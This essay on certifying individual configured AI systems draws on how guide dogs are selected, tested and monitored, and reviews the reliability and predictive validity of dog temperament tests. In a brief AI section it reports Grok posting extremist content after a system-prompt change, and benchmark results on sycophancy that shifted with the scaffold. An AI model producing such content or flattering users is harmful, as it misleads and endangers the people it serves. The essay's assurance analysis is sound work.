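# Certifying individual AI systems for specific uses: what the testing of working animals shows

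## Approving a type and certifying an individual

Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that a product, person or animal meets a stated standard. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) observe that societies license or certify people and tools that can cause harm, such as surgeons and chainsaws, and that the two kinds of certificate rest on different evidence. A tool is certified to work within set limits, provided its owner maintains it. A person has to show understanding and skill in an examination, and may have to keep demonstrating them afterwards. They then ask what could serve the same purpose for a machine that acts with no human directly in control.

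Working animals are an older example of the same problem. A guide dog leads a blind person through traffic, but nobody can tell from a dog's anatomy how it will behave at a kerb. The organisations that supply guide dogs therefore observe each dog's behaviour for most of two years before anyone depends on it.

AI assurance is the work of giving people outside a developer good reason to rely on an AI system, or to refuse to. Its practitioners could in principle adopt the guide dog method and certify one AI system, in one configuration, for one use. No current AI assurance scheme appears to be modelled on the testing of working animals, so the case for doing this is an argument by analogy. It holds only to the extent that the animal methods work and AI systems resemble animals in the relevant ways.

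### A type, an individual, an individual in its context

An assessor can approve a type, an individual, or an individual in a stated context of use, meaning the task, users, surroundings, permissions and supervision for which a certificate holds. Aviation has a separate document for each. Under the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (the eCFR is the US government's online text of federal regulations), a manufacturer obtains a type certificate for a design. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness approval, in which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies that it conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. An airline needs further permission to use that aircraft. Under the eCFR's *Contents of operations specifications*, a scheduled airline must hold a list of the aircraft it may use, by serial number, along with the kinds of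 operation, the routes and the airports. It may not fly an aircraft or use an airport that is missing from the list, so an aircraft with an approved design and its own airworthiness approval may still lack permission to fly a given route.

The same distinctions apply to human drivers. A rule that anyone over seventeen may drive would be class-level approval, because it would give permission to a whole type. A driving licence is individual certification, because an examiner has watched that person drive. A licence valid only for automatic cars certifies the person for a particular context.

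A landlord who accepts Labradors but no other breed of dog is approving a type, and a law that bans a breed rejects a type. A certificate for one Labrador that has passed its tests applies to an individual. A certificate for that Labrador to guide a particular woman on her own routes applies to an individual in a context.

An inspector can learn more about an individual aircraft from its type than a tester can learn about a dog from its breed. The aircraft's design has already been tested, so the inspector mainly has to establish that this copy matches it. A Labrador has no design specification to match, so although its breed and parents can raise the odds that it will make a guide dog, testers have to learn the rest from the dog itself. AI systems fall between the two, because a developer can copy a model exactly, but customers can then set up the copies in very different ways.

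### One guide dog, from litter to retirement

The International Guide Dog Federation's *IGDF Standards 2026* (2025) is the rulebook for the guide dog organisations that the Federation accredits. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The British charity Guide Dogs, a Federation member, had 3,197 working partnerships at the end of 2024, according to its *Guide dog facts*.

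Before a guide dog is conceived, the people who run the breeding programme decide which adults may breed. They use hip and elbow X-rays, eye and heart examinations, DNA tests and a behaviour assessment of every breeding dog. This decision is the closest the process comes to approving a type, and it only gives the litter better prospects than average.

At about eight weeks, the puppy moves in with a volunteer puppy raiser, who teaches it basic cues and gets it used to streets, noises and strangers, according to Guide Dogs' *Training with a guide dog*. The International Guide Dog Federation sets no pass mark for this stage, but it requires that a professional take responsibility for the programme and that records of each puppy's behaviour be detailed enough for staff to judge progress.

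Before entering training, the dog must pass its first formal assessment, which takes place when it is at least twelve months old. Competent staff assess whether it is physically and temperamentally fit. It must be healthy, confident among strange sights and sounds, able to concentrate despite distractions and low in chase instinct. It must not be sound-shy or "aggressive in any way". Its appearance must also be suitable, so that the client does not have to put up with frequent unkind remarks from passers-by.

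Formal training at Guide Dogs starts when a dog is around fourteen months old, usually lasts about six months and covers 37 behaviours. The dog learns to treat a kerb as a cue to stop. It also learns when to disobey, such as when the handler gives the cue "forward" and a vehicle is coming. A guide dog trainer brings the dog up to the standard for matching. To qualify in that role, the trainer must have trained at least six dogs.

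A different professional, the guide dog mobility instructor, must then assess each dog's work before a client receives it, partly while wearing a blindfold. The instructor is qualified to train both the dogs and the people who work with them, and might unintentionally use sight to help the dog if not blindfolded. Under the International Guide Dog Federation rules, the dog has to stop at changes of level, leave enough clearance around obstacles, deal with obstacles at head height, cross roads in a straight line and stay put when a vehicle would cut across its path. The dog may show ordinary distraction if it readily returns to work when told. The handler decides when to start across a road.

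An instructor is also responsible for matching the dog with an applicant, sometimes with help from a panel. By then the applicant has gone through an assessment too, which can cover road crossings and knowledge of the routes the pair would use. The instructor compares size, walking speed, gait, temperament, home life and the number and kind of routes. A dog that thrives in a busy city may not suit a village, so Guide Dogs trains city-bound dogs in cities.

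The dog and client then train together, for at least ten days under the International Guide Dog Federation's rules and for five weeks at Guide Dogs. Afterwards, one or more experts evaluate the client, the dog and how they work together. The Federation says that the person who delivered the training "should not" be the sole certifier of the team. Because this is only a recommendation, an accredited organisation could let the instructor alone certify the team, even though the instructor's own teaching is also being judged.

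A team that passes receives an identity card or a signed document, which has legal consequences. In Britain, people with qualified assistance dogs may take them into almost all premises and onto almost all transport, but shopkeepers can refuse a dog that is still in training.

The organisation must keep offering support for the lifetime of the team. Retirement has no fixed date. According to Guide Dogs' *The retirement of your guide dog*, a specialist raises the subject when the dog is about eight, though the dog may work for a few more years. Guide Dogs' general facts give the average retirement age as nine or ten. The organisation must also have a policy for withdrawing a dog earlier if it becomes unsuitable for work or the work is bad for it.

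The International Guide Dog Federation's glossary lists the instructor, the dog and the team as separate things to certify, each at its own time. The federation uses the word "accreditation" for its assessment of the organisation that issues the certificates, which it repeats every five years, according to its *IGDF Standards Overview*. British law does not require accreditation, and anyone may train a guide dog.

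### Selecting, qualifying and monitoring

Guide dog staff assess dogs for different purposes at different ages, and the results are easily confused. Selection tests are used to decide which dogs to train, qualification tests to decide which dogs may work, and monitoring in service to check whether a dog's certificate can still be relied on.

Selection exists largely because training is expensive. Guide Dogs puts the cost of breeding, raising and training one dog at £77,000. Trybocka (2022), in *Character assessment testing to test suitability for guide dogs*, first published in 2010 when the author was a researcher at the charity, explains that most dogs that fail can learn the tasks, but fear then interferes with their performance. Selection tests are therefore meant to measure temperament, meaning fairly stable individual differences in emotional and behavioural response, rather than learned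 skill. Staff score each dog's responses to a test battery, a fixed series of situations involving sudden noises, street furniture, a tunnel and a flight of open steps. They are trying to forecast from about an hour with an untrained dog how it will perform many months later.

An instructor who tests a guide dog by walking blindfolded with it has an easier inference to make than an assessor who tests a dog in a simulated setting, such as a tunnel in a test yard. The guide dog is doing its actual job on real pavements, so the instructor only has to judge whether it does the job well enough. The instructor must still predict years of walks from a few.

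Monitoring is meant to catch changes that happen after both tests. Dogs age, clients move house, and a frightening accident can change how a dog behaves near traffic. Vets and instructors do part of the monitoring. Much of the rest falls to the owner, whom Guide Dogs asks to watch for slower reactions and occasional mistakes. This arrangement is uncomfortable because the owner, who is best placed to notice a lapse, is also the one endangered by it.

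Evidence that a test works for one of these jobs does not show that it works for another. A selection test that misjudges a fifth of dogs could still save a charity a lot of money, since training will expose most of the unsuitable dogs it lets through. The same error rate in a qualification test would send blind people into traffic with frightened dogs. Trybocka gives a mild example of a test being considered for a second use. The charity built its battery to choose breeding stock and only afterwards began checking whether the scores predicted success in guide training. Early results were reasonable, but the staff still wanted more data before relying on the scores to predict it.

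### How to tell whether a test is any good

A test can fail because its scores don't repeat, whatever it is meant to predict. Inter-rater reliability is how far different observers give the same performance the same score. Raw agreement can overstate it, because assessors who pass most dogs will often agree by chance. If two assessors each pass 95 dogs in every 100 at random, they will agree on about 90 per cent of dogs, so careful researchers report a figure corrected for chance. Test-retest reliability is how far individuals keep the same scores, or the same rank order, when an assessor tests them again. If a dog is bold on Monday and cowers on Thursday, an assessor can learn little about it from either score.

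Predictive validity is how well scores forecast a later outcome, such as qualifying or working safely. Researchers often express it as a correlation, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. A reliable test can still have low predictive validity. Bathroom scales would rank a kennel of dogs almost identically every day, but the rankings would be of little use in predicting which dogs can guide. In classical test theory, low reliability also limits predictive validity, because a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.5 therefore cannot correlate with later success at more than about 0.7.

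Many decisions about dogs are yes or no, and a small table is more useful for these than a correlation. As an invented example, suppose staff test 1,000 young dogs and later find out how each one turned out.

| | Truly unsuitable | Truly suitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 150 | 80 | 230 |
| Cleared by the test | 50 | 720 | 770 |

The base rate is the share of the tested population that has the outcome, here 200 unsuitable dogs in 1,000, or 20 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of unsuitable dogs that the test flags, 150 of 200, or 75 per cent. Specificity is the share of suitable dogs that it clears, 720 of 800, or 90 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged dogs that are unsuitable, 150 of 230, or about 65 per cent. Anyone deciding what to do with a flagged dog needs the positive predictive value, but people often quote sensitivity instead.

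The two can differ greatly. If the same test is used on a population in which only 20 dogs in 1,000 are unsuitable, it flags 15 of those 20, along with 98 of the 980 suitable dogs. Most of the rejected dogs are then suitable, and positive predictive value drops to 13 per cent solely because the population has changed.

Real programmes can seldom fill in the whole table. If staff release every dog that the test flags, nobody finds out which of those dogs would have made good guides. The top row remains a guess, and a test can keep a good reputation for years based on rejections that nobody checked.

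### One AI system, one job

For AI, the question is what it would take to certify a configured AI system for one job. A configured AI system is a model version together with its instructions, tools, memory, data sources, safeguards and permissions. Most published safety evidence concerns the model alone. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) distinguishes model safety, which treats the model as a generator of answers, from agent safety, which is a property of the model working through a particular harness (the software that controls it) in a particular environment, where it can alter files or change permissions.

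In July 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting anti-Semitic and other extremist material on the social network X, including praise of Nazis. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's account, which traced the change to an update on 7 July. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated line in the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user writes to it, and said the underlying model was not at fault. xAI had an interest in that explanation, but if it is right, a certificate for the model would have remained valid while Grok was posting this material.

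In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how much the set-up matters by running six models from February 2026 through four safety benchmarks. Each model ran once on its own and once inside each of three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for instance by splitting a task among several copies. Over 60,112 scored answers, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in results, and two of the three scaffolds moved the average score by less than two percentage points. These results support the view that approving models is good enough.

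Averages across models are less reassuring to someone who has to certify a single system. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points on the same items. Part of the explanation is probably that the scaffold dropped the multiple-choice options before passing questions on. Gringras found that format alone can shift scores by 5 to 20 points, so the models' safety may have changed less than their scores did. But a certifier would be working from those scores, and the averages did not reveal either shift.

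Model developers cannot test every arrangement themselves because, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out, outsiders can build an available model into any number of scaffolds, and the developer controls few of these. The makers of finished agents have not filled this gap either. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They found agent-specific safety reports for only four, and no information about outside testing for 23.

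There is still a reasonable case for certifying only the model. Staufer and colleagues note that nearly all of those agents ran on three families of models, so evaluators could concentrate on a few targets. The small average effect in Gringras's data also supports this approach. Thorough tests of a few models might well prevent more harm than hasty tests of ten thousand configurations. Guide dog organisations put effort into breeding for much the same reason, but they still test each dog before placing it with a client, however good its parents were.

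A certificate for one system would need most of what the guide dog has: a stated job, an examination of the system as the customer will use it, an examiner who did not build it, and someone who monitors it afterwards and can withdraw approval. It would also need a rule, which dogs hardly require, about which changes are large enough to end the certificate and call for a new test, since an operator can rewrite a system's instructions in an afternoon. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the CDEI, a UK government body for data and AI policy, suggests that such certificates will be slow to arrive. CDEI staff interviewed experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices, and found that certification was consistently among the last pieces of governance to mature, because agreed standards and ways of testing against them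 had to come first. They still wanted discussion of which form of certification would suit AI assurance to start at once, while the standards were being written.

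## How a dog temperament test works and how well its scores repeat

A temperament test is of little use to a guide dog charity if a puppy that scores well would score badly three months later. Harvey, Craigon and colleagues (2016) designed a test for young guide dogs, ran it twice on many of the puppies, and recorded which ones later qualified as guide dogs (*Test-retest reliability and predictive validity of a juvenile guide dog behavior test*). The charity Guide Dogs helped to fund the work and approved the paper for publication.

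### Eleven short situations in a village hall

The study covered 93 puppies, nearly all of them Labradors, golden retrievers or crosses of the two. Volunteer puppy raisers brought them to one of 21 village halls, church halls and community centres when the puppies were about five months old, and again at about eight months. In each hall the researchers marked out an arena of 6.5 by 4.5 metres with rows of chairs, and they set up a short walk outside. The whole test took less than 20 minutes. The researchers wanted situations that a puppy could meet on an ordinary day, so they left out anything likely to frighten a dog badly.

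The dog first met the experimenter who would handle it, who was a stranger to it. The volunteer then told it to sit, wait and lie down, and the experimenter repeated the commands. Next the dog walked along a raised foam path. The experimenter felt its ears, legs and paws while a colleague held its collar or kept it still with a treat. The experimenter then held a treat behind a rubber ring, so that the dog had to put its head through to reach it. The experimenter also laid a folded tea towel on the dog's back and watched its reaction for ten seconds.

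Outdoors, the experimenter led the dog past paper plates of chopped hot dog sausage, because scavenging on walks is a known problem in guide dogs. An adapted remote-control car then quickly pulled a toy robin across the path from one cardboard box to another. The dog next encountered two plastic decoy pigeons, and finally a person who stood still and looked at the dog.

One rater later scored the videos over five months, using an ethogram (a list of behaviours that the researchers had defined in advance). A jump meant that both front paws were off the ground at once. Pulling towards the sausage had three grades: "none" if the dog's weight was even on all four feet, "medium" if it strained forward with every paw on the ground, and "strong" if a front paw came up. Other items were a yes or no (whether the dog barked), a count (bouts of whining) or a time (seconds spent facing the food after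 the handler first called the dog away).

### Counting behaviour or judging it

This way of scoring is called coding. The alternative is rating, in which an observer turns an overall impression into a mark. *Comparing the predictive validity of behavioral codings and behavioral ratings* (McGarrity, Sinn and colleagues, 2016) describes how staff of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) rated young explosives-detection dogs. A tester walked each dog through a busy place and marked its confidence from 1 to 5. Signs of low confidence included freezing, avoiding things and staring at them for too long. *A comparison of the predictive validity of two ratings methods* (Wilsson and Sinn) distinguishes two kinds of rating. A behavioural rating usually grades one reaction, such as the response to a noise, while a subjective rating grades a trait, such as confidence, across many observations.

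An experienced rater can weigh everything the dog did, and small errors of observation tend to cancel out in the overall mark, but the rater's prejudices also affect the mark. Coding leaves less to judgement, but it is slow, and each item records only a small part of the dog's behaviour.

McGarrity and colleagues compared rating with coding on 52 dogs to see which better predicted whether trainers would accept a dog for detection work. They used nine ratings and 23 codings from tests at three, six, nine and twelve months. The two methods did about equally well, classifying between 84.6 and 88.5 per cent of the dogs correctly, or 44 to 46 dogs. But the trainers accepted 43 of the 52, so predicting acceptance for every dog would have been right for 43. That left little room for improvement, so the study was unlikely to show that either method was better.

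TSA staff routinely rated dogs on 18 items, but the researchers had to drop half of them because the scores did not vary between dogs. If every dog gets a 4 on an item, the scores may agree perfectly from one test to the next, but they do not help anyone choose between dogs.

*Personality Consistency in Dogs* (Fratkin, Sinn and colleagues, 2013) pooled 31 studies that had measured the same dogs' behaviour at least twice. The average correlation between the first and second measurements was 0.42 for both codings and ratings, so a programme can reasonably choose between them on cost. The raters may not need to be experts. In *Do you see what I see?*, a study of military and explosives-detection dogs, non-experts with minimal training rated dogs from video, and their agreement was generally good.

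### Which scores came back after three months

Many tests now in use on dogs have never had a robust check of reliability or validity, according to *Applied personality assessment in domestic dogs* (Rayment, De Groef and colleagues, 2015). Harvey and colleagues first checked whether their rater scored consistently, by having the same person score 40 of the videos again about two years later. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, all 17 graded, counted or timed measures scored above 0.6, and 14 of them scored above 0.75. Of the 16 yes-or-no measures, 14 scored above 0.6. The lowest, at 0.35, was whether the dog licked the experimenters during the body check.

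That is good agreement between one person's repeated scores. Nobody else scored the videos, so the study did not measure inter-rater reliability, and the researchers accept that any organisation using several raters would have to measure it.

Sixty-nine of the puppies took the test at both ages, and 25 measures showed a statistically significant correlation between the two. When researchers check dozens of measures, a few will pass by chance, so Harvey and colleagues also applied a stricter threshold, which 18 measures met. Jumping repeated best, with a correlation of 0.67, followed by approaching the robin (0.61) and trying to remove the tea towel on its second appearance (0.60).

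A puppy's response to "sit", "wait" or "down" at five months did not reliably predict its response at eight months, whether the volunteer or the stranger gave the command. The researchers suggest that obedience may not be part of a dog's personality, since it depends so heavily on how much training the dog has had and how good that training was. Obedience is easy to observe and seems relevant to guiding, but someone who tests it at five months may mostly be measuring how far the volunteer has got with training.

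The average correlation was 0.41 for the 25 significant measures and 0.45 for the 18 that passed the stricter threshold. Both averages overstate the test's repeatability because they leave out roughly twenty measures that did not repeat. If those had an average correlation of 0.1, which is only a guess, the average for the whole test would be about 0.27.

### What a correlation of 0.4 means for one dog

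Suppose 100 puppies take a test twice, the scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between the two occasions is 0.4. If a puppy ranks 10th the first time, the best guess for its second rank is about 30th, with an 80 per cent chance that it falls between 5th and 75th. A puppy that ranks in the top half the first time has a 63 per cent chance of doing so again, compared with 50 per cent by chance alone.

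Many of the guide dog measures were yes or no. For example, if half the puppies bark during each of two tests and the correlation between the results is 0.4, then 70 in every 100 puppies will get the same result both times, compared with 50 by chance.

A breeder could still make good use of such a test. The twenty highest scorers out of 100 would, as a group, score clearly above average the second time, and a breeding programme can tolerate mistakes about particular dogs. The test is much less useful for certifying one dog for one client. The National Canine Research Council's *Behavior evaluations* cites a 2019 review by Patronek, Bradley and Arps that treats the difference between predictive validity and predictive ability as one of five main problems in this field. Scores can be related to an outcome across a group and still be a poor basis for deciding about an individual.

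### How many failures the test caught

Of the 93 puppies, 61 qualified as guide dogs and the charity withdrew 22 because of their behaviour. The researchers excluded the others, which had left for health reasons or gone into breeding. They then built one statistical model for each age, which combined several measures to estimate the probability that a dog would be withdrawn.

The 5-month model classified 79.7 per cent of dogs correctly and the 8-month model 87.3 per cent. Of the 73 dogs with 5-month scores, 52 qualified, so predicting that every dog would qualify would have been right 71 per cent of the time. Of the 72 dogs with 8-month scores, 56 qualified, so the same prediction would have been right 78 per cent of the time. The models therefore beat that prediction by about nine percentage points at each age, which is six or seven dogs.

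Even that advantage is probably overstated, because Harvey and colleagues report no test of their model on dogs that weren't used to build it. They searched dozens of measures for ones associated with withdrawal in these puppies, fitted a model to those measures, and then counted how often it was right about the same puppies. A model built this way picks up accidents of the sample along with any real pattern.

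There are signs that this happened. The researchers kept any measure that passed a statistical test so lenient that a useless measure would pass one time in ten. With around 45 measures, four or five should pass by chance at each age, and ten passed each time. Only the time a dog spent facing the sausages was significantly related to the outcome at both ages. Dogs that stared at the food for longer were more likely to be withdrawn, which is easy to believe.

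The paper also mislabels a statistic, which changes how useful the test appears. It gives "positive predictive values" of 55 per cent at five months and 50 per cent at eight for a rule under which the charity would flag every dog whose estimated probability of withdrawal was above 60 per cent. But those figures are the test's sensitivity, the share of withdrawn dogs that it flagged. The true positive predictive value, the share of flagged dogs that were withdrawn, was 92 per cent at five months and 80 per cent at eight. The paper gives these figures in the same sentence as the mislabelled ones but doesn't name the measure.

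For the 8-month test, the percentages imply the following counts.

| | Later withdrawn | Later qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 54 | 62 |
| Total | 16 | 56 | 72 |

Reading across the top row, 8 of the 10 flagged dogs were withdrawn, which is the 80 per cent. Reading down the first column, the test flagged 8 of the 16 withdrawn dogs, which is the 50 per cent. The 5-month figures fit 11 withdrawn dogs among 12 flagged, with another nine or so missed. (The paper is also inconsistent about the cut-off for the older dogs, giving 60 per cent in the text and 50 per cent in a caption.)

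With the labels corrected, a flag from this test is a stronger warning than the paper suggests, and the absence of a flag is less reassuring. Only two of the ten flagged dogs in this sample were good ones, whereas a manager who took 50 per cent to be the predictive value would expect five. But half of the dogs that eventually failed had not been flagged. The researchers also say their figures compare well with 8 and 33 per cent from two earlier puppy tests, but that comparison is fair only if those percentages measured the same thing.

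With only ten flagged dogs, a result of 8 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 50 to 94 per cent. That range does not account for the lack of held-out dogs.

Harvey and colleagues suggest using the probabilities cautiously. Staff would automatically drop only dogs with at least a 90 per cent chance of withdrawal. They would watch dogs between 60 and 90 per cent more closely and might try to keep them in training with extra help. Dogs below 10 per cent could move through training faster or become candidates for breeding. Giving the middle group more attention seems the most defensible of these uses, since a wrongly flagged dog loses nothing by it.

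### Military dogs, judged on separate data

Sinn, Gosling and Hilliard (2010), in *Personality and performance in military working dogs*, used separate data to study a 15-item test that the US Department of Defense had used to choose dogs for patrol work and for detecting substances by smell. Each dog took the test three times before training. Agreement between raters was high on average, at 0.77, but fell below 0.40 for some items on some occasions.

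Scores on most items repeated well over short intervals, with correlations above 0.50, but the correlations fell below 0.40 as the interval grew. Harvey and colleagues, summarising that work, put the dividing line at about 30 days. When Sinn and colleagues merged the items into four broader traits, including "object focus" and "sharpness", the correlations for those traits fell in the same way.

They then tried to predict which dogs would gain certification, and checked the predictions on independent data. Breed, sex and behaviour in the early tests did not help, but behaviour in the final test helped a little. Two of the broad traits and three single items were related to certification for patrol work, with or without detection. A one-unit rise in one of these scores multiplied a dog's odds of success by between 1.7 and 2.8, which would raise an even chance to between 63 and 74 per cent.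 Adding behaviour to the models reduced prediction errors by only 2 to 7 per cent, and nothing improved the predictions for dogs certified in detection alone.

These modest results may understate what the test can do. The analysis included only dogs that had completed all three tests, so it left out those that staff had already rejected, a problem statisticians call range restriction. If the most fearful dogs have been rejected, the remaining dogs differ less in fearfulness, and a measure of fearfulness will seem to predict less than it would among all the dogs that started.

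So the guide dog results are probably too good and the military results perhaps too poor. The tests, dogs and jobs differed, so it would be rash to average the results. Still, the military study is better evidence of how a test performs on dogs it has not been tried on before, and it gives little support for trusting a score from early in a dog's life.

### Age, interval and trait

Fratkin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.43 between dogs' first and later measurements, based on 822 estimates from 31 studies. Dogs first tested as adults were much more consistent than dogs first tested before twelve months of age.

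| Age at first test | Retest within 10 weeks | Retest at 10–24 weeks | Retest after 24 weeks | All intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 months | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Over 12 months | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

The apparent rise across the puppy row may be due to chance, since the differences were not statistically significant. The fall for adults, from 0.60 to 0.32, was significant. Each interval's average is based on only four to eight studies.

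The guide dog test's average of 0.41 and the meta-analysis's mean of 0.34 were calculated differently, although Harvey and colleagues say the first compares favourably with the second. The 0.34 covers only puppies retested after 10 to 24 weeks, which suits the guide dog test's gap of three months. But Fratkin and colleagues averaged every estimate they could find, including 114 that were below zero, while the guide dog average left out the measures that failed. Calculated the same way, the guide dog average might well have been below 0.34.

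Among puppies, consistency also depended on the trait. Aggression was the most consistent at 0.51, though only two studies had measured it. Fearfulness scored 0.24 and responsiveness to training 0.16. In adults, every trait measured in more than one study fell between 0.47 and 0.51. Fear is one of the main concerns of guide dog staff, but it is also one of the traits that puppies show least consistently.

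The meta-analysis gives a more favorable picture of puppy tests than many dog trainers do. When researchers tested dogs as puppies and again as adults, the average correlation between scores was 0.40, about the same as between two tests in puppyhood. *Ontogeny and Heritability of Cognitive and Behavioral Traits Linked to Success in Military Dogs* (MacLean and Bray, 2019) likewise found that dogs tended to keep their rank order as they grew up on traits such as interest in people and inhibitory control (the ability to hold back an impulse).

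The 0.32 for adults retested after about six months or more should concern a certifier most, because a guide dog may work for seven or eight years. An adult's score describes the dog fairly well for a few months. After that, the evidence for continuing to rely on the dog has to come mostly from watching it work.

### Why a dog's score changes

A dog's score can change because the scorer made an error, the dog changed, or the situation did. Clearer definitions and better training for scorers will reduce scoring errors, a later test may suit a dog that is still growing up, and a standard procedure can keep the situation steady.

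Scoring error is the easiest to isolate, because a rater can score the same recording twice. When the rater in the guide dog study did this, the two counts of jumping agreed at 0.97. The correlation for jumping between the two tests was 0.67, so nearly all of the change must have come from the dogs or their surroundings. For licking, the rater's two scorings agreed at only 0.35, and the correlation between tests was also 0.35. The puppies may have licked very consistently from one test to the next, but the scoring was too unreliable to show it.

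When several people rate each dog, a published reliability figure may describe one rater's scores or the average of all the raters' scores. If the agreement between any two raters is 0.5, a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.5, and a standard formula gives 0.8 for the average of four such raters. A charity that relies on the published 0.8 but sends only one assessor will get scores with a reliability of 0.5.

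Scoring error can't explain why the military dogs' retest scores matched their first scores less closely as time passed. It affects a retest after three days as much as one after three months, so a change in the dogs or in the conditions must have lowered the later correlations.

Dogs are likely to change in their first year because they are maturing and constantly learning. Harvey and colleagues explain that dogs usually reach sexual maturity between six and nine months and social maturity between twelve and twenty-four months. The rater scored the "down" command very consistently, at 0.92 for the volunteer and 0.97 for the stranger, so inconsistent scoring doesn't explain why the obedience results failed to repeat. The most likely cause seems to be three months of uneven training at home.

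Pijnenburg (2025), a master's thesis called *Assistance dog candidate selection based on temperament*, tested whether dogs at a Dutch charity reacted consistently to being startled. At six months, an observer dropped a metal box full of marbles. At thirteen months, the dogs faced the marbles again, along with an umbrella that opened suddenly and a remote-control car. Reactions at six months did not predict reactions at thirteen. Pijnenburg had expected this, reasoning that temperament is still forming in the first year. But only thirteen dogs took both tests, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant. The test had also changed between the two ages, since the later score averaged reactions to all three startles and the earlier one came from the marbles alone.

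Some differences between a dog's scores reflect its state on the day. In the guide dog study, shaking after the body check, tea towel and similar trials did not repeat between the two ages, although the rater gave identical scores when scoring the same test twice. Yet puppies that shook at five months were less likely to be withdrawn more than a year later. Harvey and colleagues suggest that shaking may help a dog cope with anxiety, and that it reveals something about the dog's state during the test. This is possible, but with so many measures, the link between shaking and later withdrawal could also be due to chance.

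The effect of a change in situation is harder to isolate, because other things usually change with it. Fratkin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.49 when researchers gave the same test twice and 0.27 when the second test was different. But a different test often meant a different place. A shelter might test a dog in its kennels and later send a questionnaire to the new owner, so the lower figure mixes the effect of the method with the effect of moving to a new home. The TSA programme changed the place on purpose, taking puppies to a general store at three months, a woodworking shop at six, an airport cargo area at nine and a passenger terminal at twelve. This made sense as preparation for the job, but age and place always changed together. McGarrity and colleagues found that ratings held steadier across the tests than codings, which depended more on the particular situation.

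Even a standard test changes slightly when it is repeated. For the 8-month test, Harvey and colleagues removed one of the two plates of sausage and moved the other further away, because the dogs had grown bigger and stronger. The dogs had also encountered the tea towel, the robin and the plastic pigeons before. A tester can in principle restore an AI system to its state before the first test, but can't do this with a dog.

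A dog's score can also depend on who handles it. In the 5-month guide dog model, the puppies most likely to qualify lay down the first time their own volunteer asked, but needed two or three requests from the stranger. High agreement between raters does not rule out a handler effect, since raters who watch the same video all see the dog with the same handler. One experimenter was the main handler throughout the guide dog study, so its results cannot show how much the puppies' scores would have changed with someone else in that role.

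Two tests can show that a dog's score changed, but they are weak evidence of whether the dog itself changed or just had an odd day. Goold and Newberry used repeated staff observations of shelter dogs, and a statistical model that separates lasting differences between dogs from changes within each dog. A guide dog charity could do something similar with the notes it already keeps on each puppy, provided the people writing them agreed in advance on what counts as a jump.

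## Whether test scores predict success at work

A charity can accept an inconsistent test if the scores still identify the dogs that will do the job. In *A Systematic Review of the Reliability and Validity of Behavioural Tests*, Brady, Cracknell and colleagues (2018) looked for evidence that test scores do this. Only 16 papers on assistance, protection and detection dogs met their criteria. Four reported how well different observers agreed, and four reported whether dogs scored similarly when retested. Brady and colleagues asked the papers' authors for more statistics but received none.

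Willingness to work, which includes searching, retrieving and responding to commands, was the most dependable predictor. It was linked to success in guide, police, military and detection dogs, although one study found it of little use for service dogs. Interest in toys predicted success in police and detection dogs, but two of three guide dog studies found no such link. Friendliness to people predicted success in some studies of guide and police dogs but not in others.

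The results for fear conflicted, which is a problem because most tests try to measure fear. Part of the conflict may come from the review by Brady and colleagues. Its results section reports that the time a young guide dog took to recover from a noise predicted success, but its discussion cites the same study for the opposite. It also reports that less fearful dogs were less likely to pass police and military training. Two other papers report the opposite for what seem to be the same two studies. *Enhanced Selection of Assistance and Explosive Detection Dogs Using Cognitive Measures* (MacLean and Hare, 2018) reports that the police puppies least reactive to noise were the most likely to pass. *Development of a modified C-BARQ for evaluating behavior in working dogs* (Hare, Essler and colleagues, 2024) reports that more fearful Swedish military dogs did worse. Fear is therefore probably a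 better warning sign than the review suggests, though the review also cites a study in which the dogs chosen for military work showed more fear than the rejected ones.

Bray, Otto and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs*, later listed 33 studies of adolescent and adult dogs, and in every study at least some of the measures predicted the outcome. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some measures will appear to predict the outcome by chance, and journals are less likely to publish studies that find nothing.

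Tests can also fail when another organisation adopts them. Guide Dogs tests its puppies at six to eight weeks, and the scores had shown some promise there. *Does a Standardized Test of Puppy Behavior Predict Guide Dog Success?* describes what happened when an American organisation, Guide Dogs for the Blind, gave the same test to 249 of its own puppies. None of the eight subtests predicted which puppies would become guides or breeding dogs. A sample of that size could miss a weak effect. Still, the two organisations train dogs for the same job, so an assessor should not assume that a test that worked in one programme will work in another.

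### Questionnaires about young guide dogs

Bray and colleagues estimate that professional programmes release 50 to 70 per cent of assistance dogs, and up to 80 per cent of those from shelters. At Guide Dogs, 27 per cent of the dogs that entered puppy raising left for behavioural reasons in 2013. Nearly three-quarters of those left during formal training, after the charity had spent a lot of money on them. Distraction accounts for about a quarter of the charity's behavioural withdrawals.

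These figures come from *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome* (Harvey, Craigon and colleagues, 2017), a much larger study than their village hall test. It covered all 1,401 dogs in the charity's programme born over about thirteen months. A training supervisor who visited each dog every month or two answered 39 questions about it at 5, 8 and 12 months, such as how often loud sounds startled it. The researchers combined the answers into seven trait scores. They kept the results from Guide Dogs until every dog had finished training, so the scores could not influence who passed.

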